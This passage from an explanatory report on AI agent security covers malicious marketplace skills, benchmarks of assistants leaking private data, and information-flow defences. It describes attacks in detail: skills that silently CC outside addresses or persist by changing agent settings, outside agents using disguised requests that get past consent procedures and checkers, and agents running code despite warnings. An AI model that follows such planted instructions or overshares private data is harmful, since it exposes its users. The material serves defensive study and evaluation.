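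These results reflect the models' own tendency to refuse. Triedman and colleagues did not test defences built specifically against prompt injection, and they suggest that some might work. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, because in the CrewAI runs with warnings, the coding agent judged the code correctly and the agent team ran it anyway.

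### How many skills are harmful?

Skills are the best-documented case of agents following strangers' instructions and running their scripts, because researchers can download them from public marketplaces. An agent loads a skill when a request matches its description. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill does. A user approves a skill once, usually without examining it, and the skill then keeps its permissions. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill that was presented as a tool for making animated images but could install ransomware.

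Estimates of how many skills are harmful range from 0.16% to 26.1%, mainly because researchers have counted different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted suspected flaws. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted skills that misbehaved in a test. Chen and colleagues looked for leaked credentials. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Snyk, examined the marketplace ClawHub and confirmed suspicious skills by hand. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gathered known malicious skills to test scanners.

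| Study | Skills examined | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 malicious (0.16%) | Harmful behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 8,126 flagged (26.1%) | Suspected flaws, from automated analysis |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022, sampled from 170,226 | 520 with credential leaks (3.1%), of which 83 malicious (0.5%) | Test runs and manual review |
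| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 malicious (1.9%) | Suspects that reviewers confirmed |
| Guo and colleagues | No fixed population | 703 malicious | Known cases, including removed skills |

The lowest estimate is a minimum. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect in an isolated container with fake credentials for up to 60 seconds. Of the 762 that did something suspicious, reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. The researchers then re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If that rate holds for the rest, there were about 80 more malicious skills. Most of the others in the sample contained code waiting for a trigger that never came during the test, so the total could be higher still.

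The 26.1% figure, by contrast, counts every skill that Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged, whether or not it was malicious. Nearly half of the flagged skills had only minor problems, such as asking for more permissions than they needed. High-severity patterns appeared in 5.2% of all skills, and the paper describes these patterns as strongly suggesting malicious intent. That seems too strong, because when the researchers manually reviewed the 87 riskiest skills, they found clear signs of malice in only 23. Some of the flagged skills were legitimate security tools, which have to look at credentials and sensitive files.

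Whether a study includes removed skills also affects its results. Liu, Wang and colleagues left out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared, some probably because they were malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used a historical copy of ClawHub that included deleted skills, which helps explain their higher rate of confirmed malware. Only eight of their 76 malicious skills were still available when they published.

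Guo and colleagues recovered deleted skills from old versions of public repositories. They started from published reports of malware and then searched for other skills by the same accounts, so their collection can't be used to estimate what share of all skills is malicious. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 skills, which suggests that few people may be responsible. About a third of the collection targeted cryptocurrency users. Liu, Chen and colleagues found 157 malicious skills, 85 of them from a single publisher. Without that publisher, the share of skills they found to be malicious would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%. A new campaign, or the removal of an old one, can change such rates considerably within weeks.

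### Malicious and careless design

Malicious skills often use instructions as well as scripts. Liu, Chen and colleagues found 84% of the individual problems in the instruction file and only 8.5% in separate code files. The instructions may tell the agent to download and run something, or to act against the user directly. One email skill told the agent to CC an outside address on every message without mentioning it. Another skill redirected the agent's requests to its language model through an attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt.

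Some malicious skills keep working after the user has stopped using them. Guo and colleagues describe one that changed the agent's settings so that the agent would fetch and run outside code at the start of every later session. Booking one trip with such a skill could therefore expose later trips too.

Most of the credential leaks Chen and colleagues found were accidental. They classed 437 of the 520 affected skills as careless and 83 as malicious. The most common fault, found in 352 skills, was printing sensitive values, typically for debugging. In an ordinary program, the printed text appears on the developer's screen, but an agent framework feeds it back into the model's context, where the model can repeat it.

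A careless skill and a hostile remote agent can together cause a leak. Suppose the travel assistant uses an honest but careless booking skill that prints the user's login token. The token is now in the assistant's context, so the booking agent, which has no access to the user's computer, could use its next message to try to get the assistant to reveal it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, 237 of the 437 careless skills passed under normal use and failed only when they processed outside content containing a hostile instruction.

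In 107 cases, the published code contained a password or key. Most of these seem to be the developers' own credentials, left in by mistake, so the leaks put the developer at more risk than the person who installs the skill. The 3.1% rate is therefore not the share of skills that put their users' private data at risk.

The risk of the code is hard to separate from the risk of the instructions. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 40.6% of the skills that included scripts, compared with 24.2% of those with only instructions. Scripts add ways to cause harm, but they also give a scanner more places to find suspicious patterns. A skill without scripts can still tell the agent to write or download some.

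The two kinds of skill also need different remedies. Developers corrected 91.6% of the cases with published credentials after Chen and colleagues reported them, although the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code. Asking the developer of a malicious skill to fix it is pointless, so the marketplace has to remove it. Marketplaces removed all the malicious skills reported by Chen and colleagues and by Liu, Chen and colleagues, but too late for anyone who had already run them.

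### What vetting can catch

A marketplace could instead scan skills before listing them. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as benign. The malicious set included the 703 real cases and 3,214 skills that a language model had generated to cover attack types rarely seen in the wild. The researchers kept a generated skill only if its behaviour in a test run passed an automated check.

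The scanner with the best overall score, Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign ones. If only 0.16% of skills are malicious, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found, a scanner with these error rates would raise about 150 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught. A marketplace would need many human reviewers to check them.

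Scanners with few false alarms tend to miss most attacks. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products, flagged only four benign skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. Among real past attacks, it caught 87.9%, because most of them delivered kinds of malware that antivirus products already recognise. VirusTotal would therefore look like one of the best choices in an evaluation based only on past attacks.

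Scanner makers' own tests can also mislead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Snyk's detectors for critical problems caught 90% to 100% of their confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. But the reviewers had picked the malicious skills from those the detectors flagged, so a high score was likely. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Snyk's Agent Scan caught 28.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 2% of the benign ones.

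Even a perfect scanner could not guarantee that a skill stays safe, because what a skill fetches at run time can change after review. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless skill of its own. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and collected only email addresses.

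All these marketplace studies examined packages that users install, so they are only indirect evidence about code that a remote agent sends during a conversation. None of them measured how often remote agents send such code or how often the receiving agent runs it. This code could be more dangerous than a skill, because the sender can write a different version for each recipient and no marketplace has a copy to scan or remove. It could also be rarer, because the attacker first has to get the user's agent to interact with them and then to accept a program. The travel assistant has little reason to accept one, since it can book a hotel by exchanging dates, prices and names. Its designer could therefore forbid it to run any code it receives in a conversation.

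## Can the agent's own model be relied on to withhold private data?

Even if the assistant refuses to run received code, it still has to read and answer the booking agent's messages. The simplest protection is for the designer to tell the model to keep private data private and let it decide what each reply should contain. This takes almost no effort, and a model can draw distinctions that are hard to write down as rules, such as how much a hotel needs to know about the user's health. But in tests from 2025 and 2026, models often disclosed too much, even when nobody was attacking them.

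### What counts as a leak

Most of these tests judge disclosures by *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. As Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) explain in *Agents That Know Too Much*, secrecy alone doesn't settle whether sharing something is acceptable under this theory. The same fact can be fine to share in one setting and wrong to share in another, depending on who tells whom and what people in those positions normally expect. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes any flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, or the terms on which the information may move. A leak is a flow that breaks the norms of the context the information came from.

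If the travel assistant sends the user's passport number to an airline that needs it to issue an international ticket, the flow is appropriate. Sending the number to a restaurant's booking agent is a leak, because the restaurant doesn't need it. It would also be a leak if the airline passed the number on to advertisers, since the user gave it for a different purpose.

The benchmarks mostly leave it to a language model to decide what the norms are. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, combined GPT-5's judgements of each personal detail from three viewpoints, ranging from strict about privacy to unconcerned. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, treated a detail as protected only if a model agreed from all three viewpoints that sharing it would be wrong. They report that human reviewers largely agreed with the results, but a particular user may be stricter or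 more relaxed than either standard.

### Requests with a plausible reason

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests a situation very close to the travel example. An assistant with access to a user's emails, calendar, purchases and medical history plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside agent that may be malicious. The benchmark has 12 invented users and 864 attacks: 611 attempts to obtain private information and 253 security attacks, in which the outside agent tries to get the assistant to do something the user doesn't want, such as cancelling an appointment or buying an upgrade. The outside agent also does its normal job, and it gives a relevant-sounding reason for each improper request.

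In one travel conversation, the outside agent put together a complete trip and then asked about the user's recent purchases of sports equipment, supposedly for a safety assessment. The assistant only needed to say that she owned her equipment, but it gave the dates, prices and shops. In the privacy attacks that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the assistant never asked for evidence that the information was required.

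The table shows the results for travel planning, the only domain in which they ran all seven models.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the trip planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
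| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

The paper's headline ranges, 37% to 88% for privacy and 2% to 60% for security, combine these travel results with averages over all three domains. Those averages cover only four of the models.

Details that the outside agent needed in a general form were the hardest to protect. In the insurance and property tasks, attacks got Claude Sonnet 4 to reveal the exact details in 91% to 94% of cases. The rate was 78% to 83% for details that were on topic but unnecessary, and 58% to 72% for unrelated details. Health information leaked in 96% of attempts when the task was insurance, but in 50% when it was buying a home. The travel user's health condition is exposed in the same way when the assistant books a hotel.

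### Do more capable models leak more?

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that stronger models leak more, but their travel results support this only loosely. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked less than the larger models in their families, and GPT-5 leaked most. But Grok 3 planned slightly more of the trip than GPT-5 and leaked much less. Weaker models may also leak less partly because they complete less of the task, since an assistant that leaves a third of the trip unplanned probably has fewer chances to reveal private data.

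Newer studies don't confirm a simple link, partly because they measure capability differently. Sharma and colleagues simulated conversations between two agents, neither of them an attacker. Each agent held the memories of a different invented person, and the first had a task, such as negotiating with a landlord or writing to a psychiatrist. They measured the share of necessary details the first agent passed on (*completeness*) and the share of inappropriate ones (leakage). Completeness and leakage rose together. Llama 3.1 8B passed on 26% of the necessary details and 0.9% of the inappropriate ones, while Qwen3 4B in its thinking mode passed on 41% and 4.0%. None of the seven models combined high completeness with low leakage.

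Model size did not have the same effect. Qwen3 4B leaked more than Qwen3 30B, which has over seven times as many parameters. Models leaked slightly more when they wrote out their reasoning before answering ("thinking mode"): 2.2% against 1.8% for Qwen3 8B, and 4.0% against 3.6% for Qwen3 4B. When conversations lengthened from one turn to six, leakage roughly tripled for Qwen3 4B in thinking mode, from 1.6% to 4.9%, but stayed flat for Qwen3 8B and below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. All of these are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

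Guo, Chen and colleagues tested current commercial models in 12 combinations of model and agent software, using 936 tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and travel sites. Every combination completed between 94% and 99% of the tasks, but the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. Differences in task success are far too small to explain that range. The software around the model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5 leaked data in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw rather than Claude Code.

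These rates are high because the researchers worded the tasks to invite oversharing without asking for it, and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked. The comparison between models is more informative than any single rate, but even the ranking can change from test to test. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked most here, but of the six models Staab and colleagues tested, it completed the most work and leaked on the fewest steps. (They built and graded their test with other Gemini models, which may have helped it.) In *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), GPT-5.4 was the most helpful of five models and leaked the least.

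In at least some models, sharing more of the information a task needs can come with more oversharing, but a capable model doesn't necessarily leak private data.

Leak rates also depend on the type of data. Averaged over all 12 agents in AgentCIScope, credit card details leaked 17.1% of the time and US social security numbers 29.4%, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Agents based on Claude and GPT-6 also protected passport numbers comparatively well. The travel user's passport number is therefore probably safer with the model than her budget ceiling, which doesn't look secret unless one considers how a seller could use it. A single test may also make a model look safer than it is. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once rose from 32.5% to 46.0%.

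### Asking the model to be careful

A general instruction to protect privacy usually helps only a little. When Wang and Zhang added one to the prompts of five models and gave them 389 tasks, the average share of tasks with a leak fell from 46.8% to 43.0%. Staab and colleagues tried a similar instruction on three models, and the share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share fell. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less useful without improving its privacy.

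Sharma and colleagues report a larger effect. They explained contextual integrity in the prompt and told the model to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before including any personal detail. This cut leakage by about 61% on average, with almost no loss of completeness, although it had little effect on the Llama models. A prompt that stressed completing the task above all else raised leakage by 39%.

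None of these prompts named particular items to withhold. An instruction never to mention the budget ceiling, for example, might work better than a general appeal to privacy, but these three studies don't test that. However, the user or designer would have to anticipate every sensitive detail, including those in emails that haven't arrived yet.

A failed instruction is also hard to notice. Staab and colleagues gave agents 986 sequences of tasks, typically six per sequence, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Without any defence, 86% to 92% of the leaks happened on steps where the agent had done what the user asked. A user who saw a confirmed booking, for example, would have no reason to check the agent's messages.

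The paper's own defence, PrivacyFlow, makes the model plan before it acts. The model first rates how sensitive the task is and lists each piece of data it intends to share, where it came from and who would receive it. It then works out what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with what they already know. Finally, it carries out the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user. This reduced the share of steps with a leak by between 53% and 80%, depending on the model. The paper calls this set-up "Reasoning", meaning the added planning stage rather than a model's built-in thinking mode, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding in *Loose Lips* that thinking models leak slightly more.

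Planning made Gemini 3.8 Flash use 2.9 times as many tokens and take 3.9 times as long. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average utility score from 0.90 to 0.72, and GPT-5.4 consulted the user on 89% of steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash still leaked on 5% of steps with PrivacyFlow, and because each sequence has several steps, a quarter of the sequences contained at least one leak.

Wang and Zhang instead use a second model to check outgoing messages. After the agent reads something, the second model lists the information flows that could result. Before the agent sends a message, the second model lets it through, replaces details with something more general, or blocks it. Leakage fell to 17.8% when the second model judged flows by contextual integrity, compared with 26.5% when it only looked for data that identified someone other than the user. Helpfulness barely changed.

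Both methods do much better than an instruction alone. But both depend on a language model to interpret the situation correctly, and neither paper's main tests included an outsider trying to mislead the model.

### When a request does not look like a request

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested agents against such an outsider in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. In one scenario, an agent legitimately holds a man's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife wants to know it. She can talk to the agent and share documents with it, but she can't change its instructions or tools. Her attacks use no prompt injection.

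The agent followed a consent procedure from earlier work by Zhang and Yang, who had used an automated search to improve attacks and defences in turn. Under this procedure, the agent must check who is asking for information, ask the person concerned for consent, and wait for a reply from that person's own account before sharing anything. The agent leaked only 1.9% and 3.0% of the private items under the two strongest attacks from the same search, which used false urgency, invented authority and faked consent.

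Shim and colleagues then designed three attacks that disguise the request for private data. The first presents the disclosure as the agent's contribution to joint work. In the second, the agent's choices during a task reveal which private facts are true, although the agent never states them. The third separates the instruction from the place where the disclosure happens. The table shows the share of private items that leaked under the procedure, under a simpler consent prompt, and under a version that had gone through one more round of the automated search.

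| Attack | Simpler consent prompt | Consent procedure | After another round of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacks | 3.4% to 3.6% | 1.9% to 3.0% | 1.2% to 1.7% |
| Joint work | 31.8% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| Revealing choices | 54.7% | 75.6% | 69.7% |
| Separate channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 39.7% |

The more elaborate procedure did better against the old attacks but worse against all the new ones. Its weakness is that the identity check and the request for consent start only when the model detects that someone has asked for information. If the model treats the task as filling in its part of a shared document, it never reaches either step, however carefully they are written.

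Shim and colleagues argue that this weakness is structural. The model decides whether a privacy rule applies by reading the conversation, and the other party writes half of that conversation. An attacker can therefore get around the rule by keeping the model from seeing that it is relevant. Adding rules to the prompt doesn't help, because the model has to recognise when those apply too.

A separate check can fail for the same reason if it reads the same text. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the researchers attacked an agent that used PrivacyChecker, an earlier tool that uses a model to judge each flow of information. The attack based on revealing choices still extracted 34.7% of the private items, because PrivacyChecker adopted the attacker's description of the exchange as coordinating treatment and approved the exchange.

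The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2. On the joint-work attack, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked even more, at 59% and 62%. None of these is among the strongest current models, which might recognise more of the disguised requests, so the leakage rates might not apply to them. The argument about who writes the conversation would still apply.

### Moving the decision outside the model

FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues propose, puts the check in ordinary program code between the agent and its tools. Each private record first gets a label that states whose it is and who may receive it. The labels can come from existing information such as email senders and document permissions. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal does the following:

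1. It reads the destination from the tool call. If the owner of the data trusts that recipient, the call goes through. If the owner has blocked the recipient, it doesn't.
2. For any other recipient, FlowSeal looks up which protected records the agent may have drawn on and whether this recipient may see them.
3. If there are records the recipient may not see, a separate model call receives those records and the proposed text, but not the conversation. It answers with one word, safe or blocked.
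4. After a block, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

An attacker can still confuse the agent, but the agent can only send data out by calling a tool, and the check runs on every such call, whether or not the agent detects a privacy risk. Leakage fell to between 0.5% and 2.3% on the three new attacks. Across all eight attacks in the study, it ranged from 0% to 3.3%.

The agent completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the simpler consent prompt, the best competing defence, and only 44.7% with the elaborate consent procedure. These tasks required no private data, so they don't show whether FlowSeal shares what it should. In a separate test, the requests were legitimate and the owner agreed whenever the agent asked. The agent delivered only 32.7% of the records with FlowSeal, compared with 61% to 86% with the other defences, mainly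 because it asked for consent less often. An assistant that so often failed to pass on a passport number its user was willing to share would miss many bookings. The user could approve her usual airline in advance, but a booking agent she has never dealt with would start out as unknown.

FlowSeal also relies on a language model for part of the decision. The separate model call handles *declassification*, the deliberate release of data that a label would otherwise hold back. The researchers prove that protected content can't reach an unauthorised recipient, but the proof holds only if this call never wrongly answers "safe". When they replaced the call with a rule that blocked everything to unknown recipients, the agent completed no legitimate tasks. With a rule that allowed everything, leakage on the joint-work attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. The call is harder to mislead than the agent because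 it doesn't see the attacker's side of the conversation, but it can still miss a paraphrase, which the researchers identify as its main weakness.

FlowSeal's other large assumption is that the tools work as described. It therefore helps against a manipulative remote agent but does little against a malicious skill, whose scripts can send data out without making the tool calls that FlowSeal checks.

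### Better resistance to prompt injection

Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their tests, partly because models have become much better at resisting it. They cite an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. This is a good reason not to judge current assistants by the attack rates of older ones. If hostile text can rarely take control of an assistant, one of the main ways to steal data through it becomes much less useful.

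To resist an injection, a model has to detect instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. That doesn't help when a booking agent asks about medical needs, because asking questions is its role and the assistant is expected to answer. Even a model that ignored every injected instruction would still have to decide how much to disclose.

An agent can leak private data even when no one is attacking it. The tasks in AgentCIScope contain no attacker, and the instructions come from the person the agent works for. Guo, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to select the tasks, so that model had leaked on every one of them at least once. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, still leaked in 36.9% of tasks with one set of agent software and 45.0% with another.

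Training may improve this kind of judgement too, and the large differences between current models suggest that improvement is possible. But the goal is harder to define than it is for planted commands, which an assistant should nearly always ignore. How it should answer a hotel's question about the user's health depends on what she wants that hotel to know, and if she has never told the assistant, it can only guess or ask her.

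## How does information-flow analysis describe a leak?

The user decides whether a hotel should learn about her health. In information-flow analysis, a designer writes such choices down as rules about data and then works out whether a program could break them. Ordinary access control enforces these rules only partly. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) notes that it restricts who can open a file but not what happens to the contents afterwards. For example, the calendar service can check the assistant's login but cannot control whether an appointment later appears in a message to the booking agent.

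### Labels and the order between them

The standard theory comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). Every piece of data gets a label, called a security class. A relation called "may flow to", usually written ⊑, specifies which movements between labels the policy permits. Information flows from *x* to *y* whenever the value of *x* affects the value of *y*, whether or not *x* is copied.

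When a program combines two values, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that both labels may flow to. For example, if a program subtracts a secret discount from a public price, the result is secret.

Denning showed that labels ordered in this way form a *lattice*, meaning that any two labels have both a join and a greatest lower bound, the most restrictive label that may flow to both. She derived this from a few assumptions that a consistent policy needs anyway. One is that the order is transitive, so if calendar data may flow into the assistant's notes, and notes may flow into messages, then calendar data may flow into messages. Without this rule, a program could achieve a forbidden flow through two permitted ones. Transitivity also makes checking easier, because a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is.

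*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses a lattice of four labels for LLMbda, the authors' small programming language for agents. Each label is a set that may contain S (secret), U (untrusted), both or neither. Information may flow from one label to another if the second contains everything in the first.

| Label | Meaning | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
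| {} | Public and trusted | All four labels |
| {U} | Public and untrusted | {U}, {S, U} |
| {S} | Secret and trusted | {S}, {S, U} |
| {S, U} | Secret and untrusted | {S, U} |

The join of two labels here is simply their union, so {S} ⊔ {U} = {S, U}.

### Why secrecy and trust run in opposite directions

The two marks come from separate traditions. In the early 1970s, Bell and LaPadula designed a model for military secrecy in which each process has a clearance. In Denning's description, a process may read only data at or below its clearance and write only to places at or above it, so information can move from unclassified to top secret but never back. Biba observed that integrity works the other way round. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, summarise his rule as keeping low-integrity data from influencing actions that require higher-integrity inputs. Trusted data may still flow into untrusted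 places.

Information may thus flow up a secrecy scale and down an integrity scale. The four-label lattice avoids these opposite directions by marking the *absence* of trust. Secrecy and distrust are then both restrictions that accumulate when values are combined, so the result is as secret as its most secret input and only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy one.

The symmetry is incomplete. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a program can damage integrity without any outside influence if it computes something wrongly. If the assistant confuses two dates that the user typed herself, the result is still labeled as trusted.

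Four labels are also too few for the travel assistant, because they can't express that the airline may have the passport number but the restaurant may not. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that consist of a set of authorised readers and a level of trust. When two values are combined, only readers authorised for both may read the result. If only the airline may read the passport number and only the hotel may read the room requirements, neither may read a note that contains both. The examples below still use four labels, which are enough to explain the theory.

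### Explicit and implicit flows

An *explicit flow* occurs when a program directly transfers a value or something computed from it. In an *implicit flow*, the program's choice of what to do reveals the value. Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate the difference with a secret number *h* and a public variable *l*. The first program below has an explicit flow, and the second has an implicit one.

```
l := h mod 2
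```

```
h := h mod 2
l := 0
if h = 1 then l := 1
```

Both programs leave *l* at 1 if the secret number *h* was odd and at 0 if it was even. Anyone who sees *l* at the end learns whether *h* was odd, even though the second program never copies *h* into *l*.

Information flows even when the program skips the assignment, because an observer who sees that *l* is still 0 at the end knows that the condition was false. To catch such flows, a checker keeps a label for the program's current position, known as the *program-counter label*. This label is secret inside a branch that depends on a secret, and so is anything the program writes there.

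Implicit flows are common in negotiation. Suppose the booking agent offers a flight for $950 and the assistant replies "too expensive" because the user's ceiling is $900. The reply doesn't state the ceiling, so a filter that searches messages for it would let the reply through. But the booking agent can now infer that the ceiling is probably below $950, and it could narrow the range with further offers.

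### Two messages, step by step

We can apply the theory to the travel assistant by assuming, for now, that a conventional program assembles its messages from separate values. The designer might label these values as follows.

| Value | Label |
|---|---|
| Fixed wording in the assistant's program | {} |
| Destination, which the user wants sellers to know | {} |
| Passport number, budget ceiling and health condition | {S} |
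| Calendar entries that the user wrote | {S} |
| Calendar invitations that other people sent | {S, U} |
| The booking agent's card, protocol documents, fares and questions | {U} |

Each *sink*, an operation that sends data out or changes something, has a limit on the kinds of data it may use. A message to the booking agent has the limit {U}, so it may contain untrusted data but no secrets. Payments and calendar changes have the limit {S}, so they may use secrets but no untrusted data.

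The assistant first wants to ask whether the second fare to Lisbon includes a suitcase:

1. The program takes the fixed wording and the destination, both labelled {}.
2. It adds the name of the fare from the booking agent's list, labelled {U}.
3. The join of the three labels is {U}.
4. {U} may flow to the limit {U}, so the message goes out.

Next, the assistant wants to ask for a flight under $900:

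1. The program again starts with fixed wording, labelled {}.
2. It adds the budget ceiling, labelled {S}.
3. The join is {S}.
4. {S} may not flow to {U}, so the program refuses to send the message.

The reply "too expensive" would fail too. The program chose it by comparing a fare labelled {U} with a ceiling labelled {S}, so the program-counter label inside that branch is {S, U}, and the reply has the same label even though its words look harmless.

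### Noninterference

These rules are useful only if they prevent leaks, and showing that they do requires a definition of a leak that doesn't mention labels on individual steps. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives such a definition for a machine that several users operate by typing commands. One group of users doesn't interfere with a second group if the second group would see the same outputs with all of the first group's commands deleted from the history.

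For programs, the usual definition compares two runs. Write *s₁* =L *s₂* if two sets of inputs agree on everything public, and ≈L if an observer who sees only public outputs can't tell two behaviours apart. A program *C* satisfies *noninterference* if:

> for all inputs *s₁* and *s₂*: if *s₁* =L *s₂*, then *C*(*s₁*) ≈L *C*(*s₂*)

Noninterference requires that two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are. For example, two users might make the same request and differ only in their budget ceilings, $900 and $1,400. If the booking agent behaves the same way towards both, their assistants must send it the same messages. The reply "too expensive" to a $950 offer violates this, because only the first user's assistant would send it.

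The definition also covers integrity if the untrusted inputs vary instead of the secret ones. Two runs that differ only in what the booking agent wrote must then make the same changes to the user's calendar.

Noninterference compares runs, so inspecting a single run can't confirm it. A transcript may show that the assistant disclosed a passport number, but not that it would have sent the same messages if the user's secret had been different. The leak rates in the previous section come from finding private details in what agents sent or shared, so even low rates would not establish noninterference.

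Noninterference also depends on the labels. If the designer marks the budget ceiling as public by mistake, a program that sends it to every seller still satisfies noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer therefore wanted designers to find out what a community of users needs before formalising anything.

### Runs that don't finish and runs that vary

Most practical systems guarantee a weaker property, *termination-insensitive noninterference*, which compares only pairs of runs that both finish. This allows a secret to influence whether the program finishes. For example, a program that loops forever if the secret number is 1 and stops otherwise satisfies the weaker property, but not a version that takes termination into account.

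This exception matters for agents because a monitor that blocks a message stops the run, and the theory treats a stopped run like one that never finishes. If the booking agent receives no answer, it may be able to infer that the answer depended on a secret. One such inference reveals little, but Garby and colleagues warn that an attacker can extract a secret one bit at a time if software outside the monitor automatically restarts blocked runs.

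A language model's output varies from run to run, so it makes no sense to require identical messages whatever the secret is. Requiring only that the same messages be *possible* would still allow leaks. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that sometimes outputs a four-digit PIN and sometimes a random number. Any number can appear whatever the PIN is, but the real PIN appears more often.

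*Probabilistic noninterference* allows the assistant's messages to vary, but the probability of each public output must stay the same when only the secrets change. If the assistant asked for a discount in 70% of conversations when the budget ceiling was low and 30% when it was high, it would violate this requirement.

Garby and colleagues combined the two ideas into *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. The invented figures below show what it allows when an assistant can send message A, send message B, or get blocked.

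| Secret | Message A | Message B | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| High ceiling, first assistant | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| High ceiling, second assistant | 30% | 70% | 0% |

The first assistant passes because the top row would match the second row exactly if half of its blocked runs had finished with A and half with B. The second assistant fails because 50% of the runs in the top row already end with A, and no way of completing the blocked runs could lower that to 30%.

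Two sets of probabilities are *compatible* if some third set is at least as large as both for every message and still adds up to no more than 100%. If neither version ever gets blocked, compatible probabilities must be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two blocking probabilities, which is 10% for the first assistant. A system that rarely blocks anything can therefore leak very little this way per run.

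Such a property can be proved without calculating a language model's output probabilities. Those probabilities are the same whenever the context is the same, so it is enough to show that secrets either never reach the model or cause its output to be labeled. Garby and colleagues treat the model as an arbitrary source of random text in their proof.

### Checking in advance and tracking during a run

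A *static* check examines a program before it runs, whereas *dynamic* tracking attaches labels to values during the run. Static checks can consider every branch and let the program-counter label drop back once a secret-dependent branch ends, because the program reaches the next line either way. Denning adds that a certified program can't leak by deliberately breaking the rules. Under dynamic tracking, a program could signal a secret through its violations to anyone who can read the record of blocked operations.

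Static checks reject some harmless programs. A typical checker would reject a program that writes a secret-dependent value into a public variable and then overwrites it with a constant, even though nothing leaks by the end. No checker can avoid all such errors, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is secure. Static checks also miss flows outside the program text, such as those caused by hardware faults or defects in the language's implementation.

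Tracking deals with the data that actually turns up, which suits an agent whose inputs nobody knows in advance. But it sees only the branch that the program takes. Fenton devised a short program, which Denning reproduces, to show the consequence. Here *a* is secret, while *b* and *c* start out public:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If *a* is true, the program skips the assignment on the second line. *c* stays false and public, so the third line sets *b* to true, and *b* stays public. If *a* is false, *c* becomes true and secret, so the program skips the assignment to *b*, which stays false and public. Either way, *b* ends up equal to *a* and labeled public.

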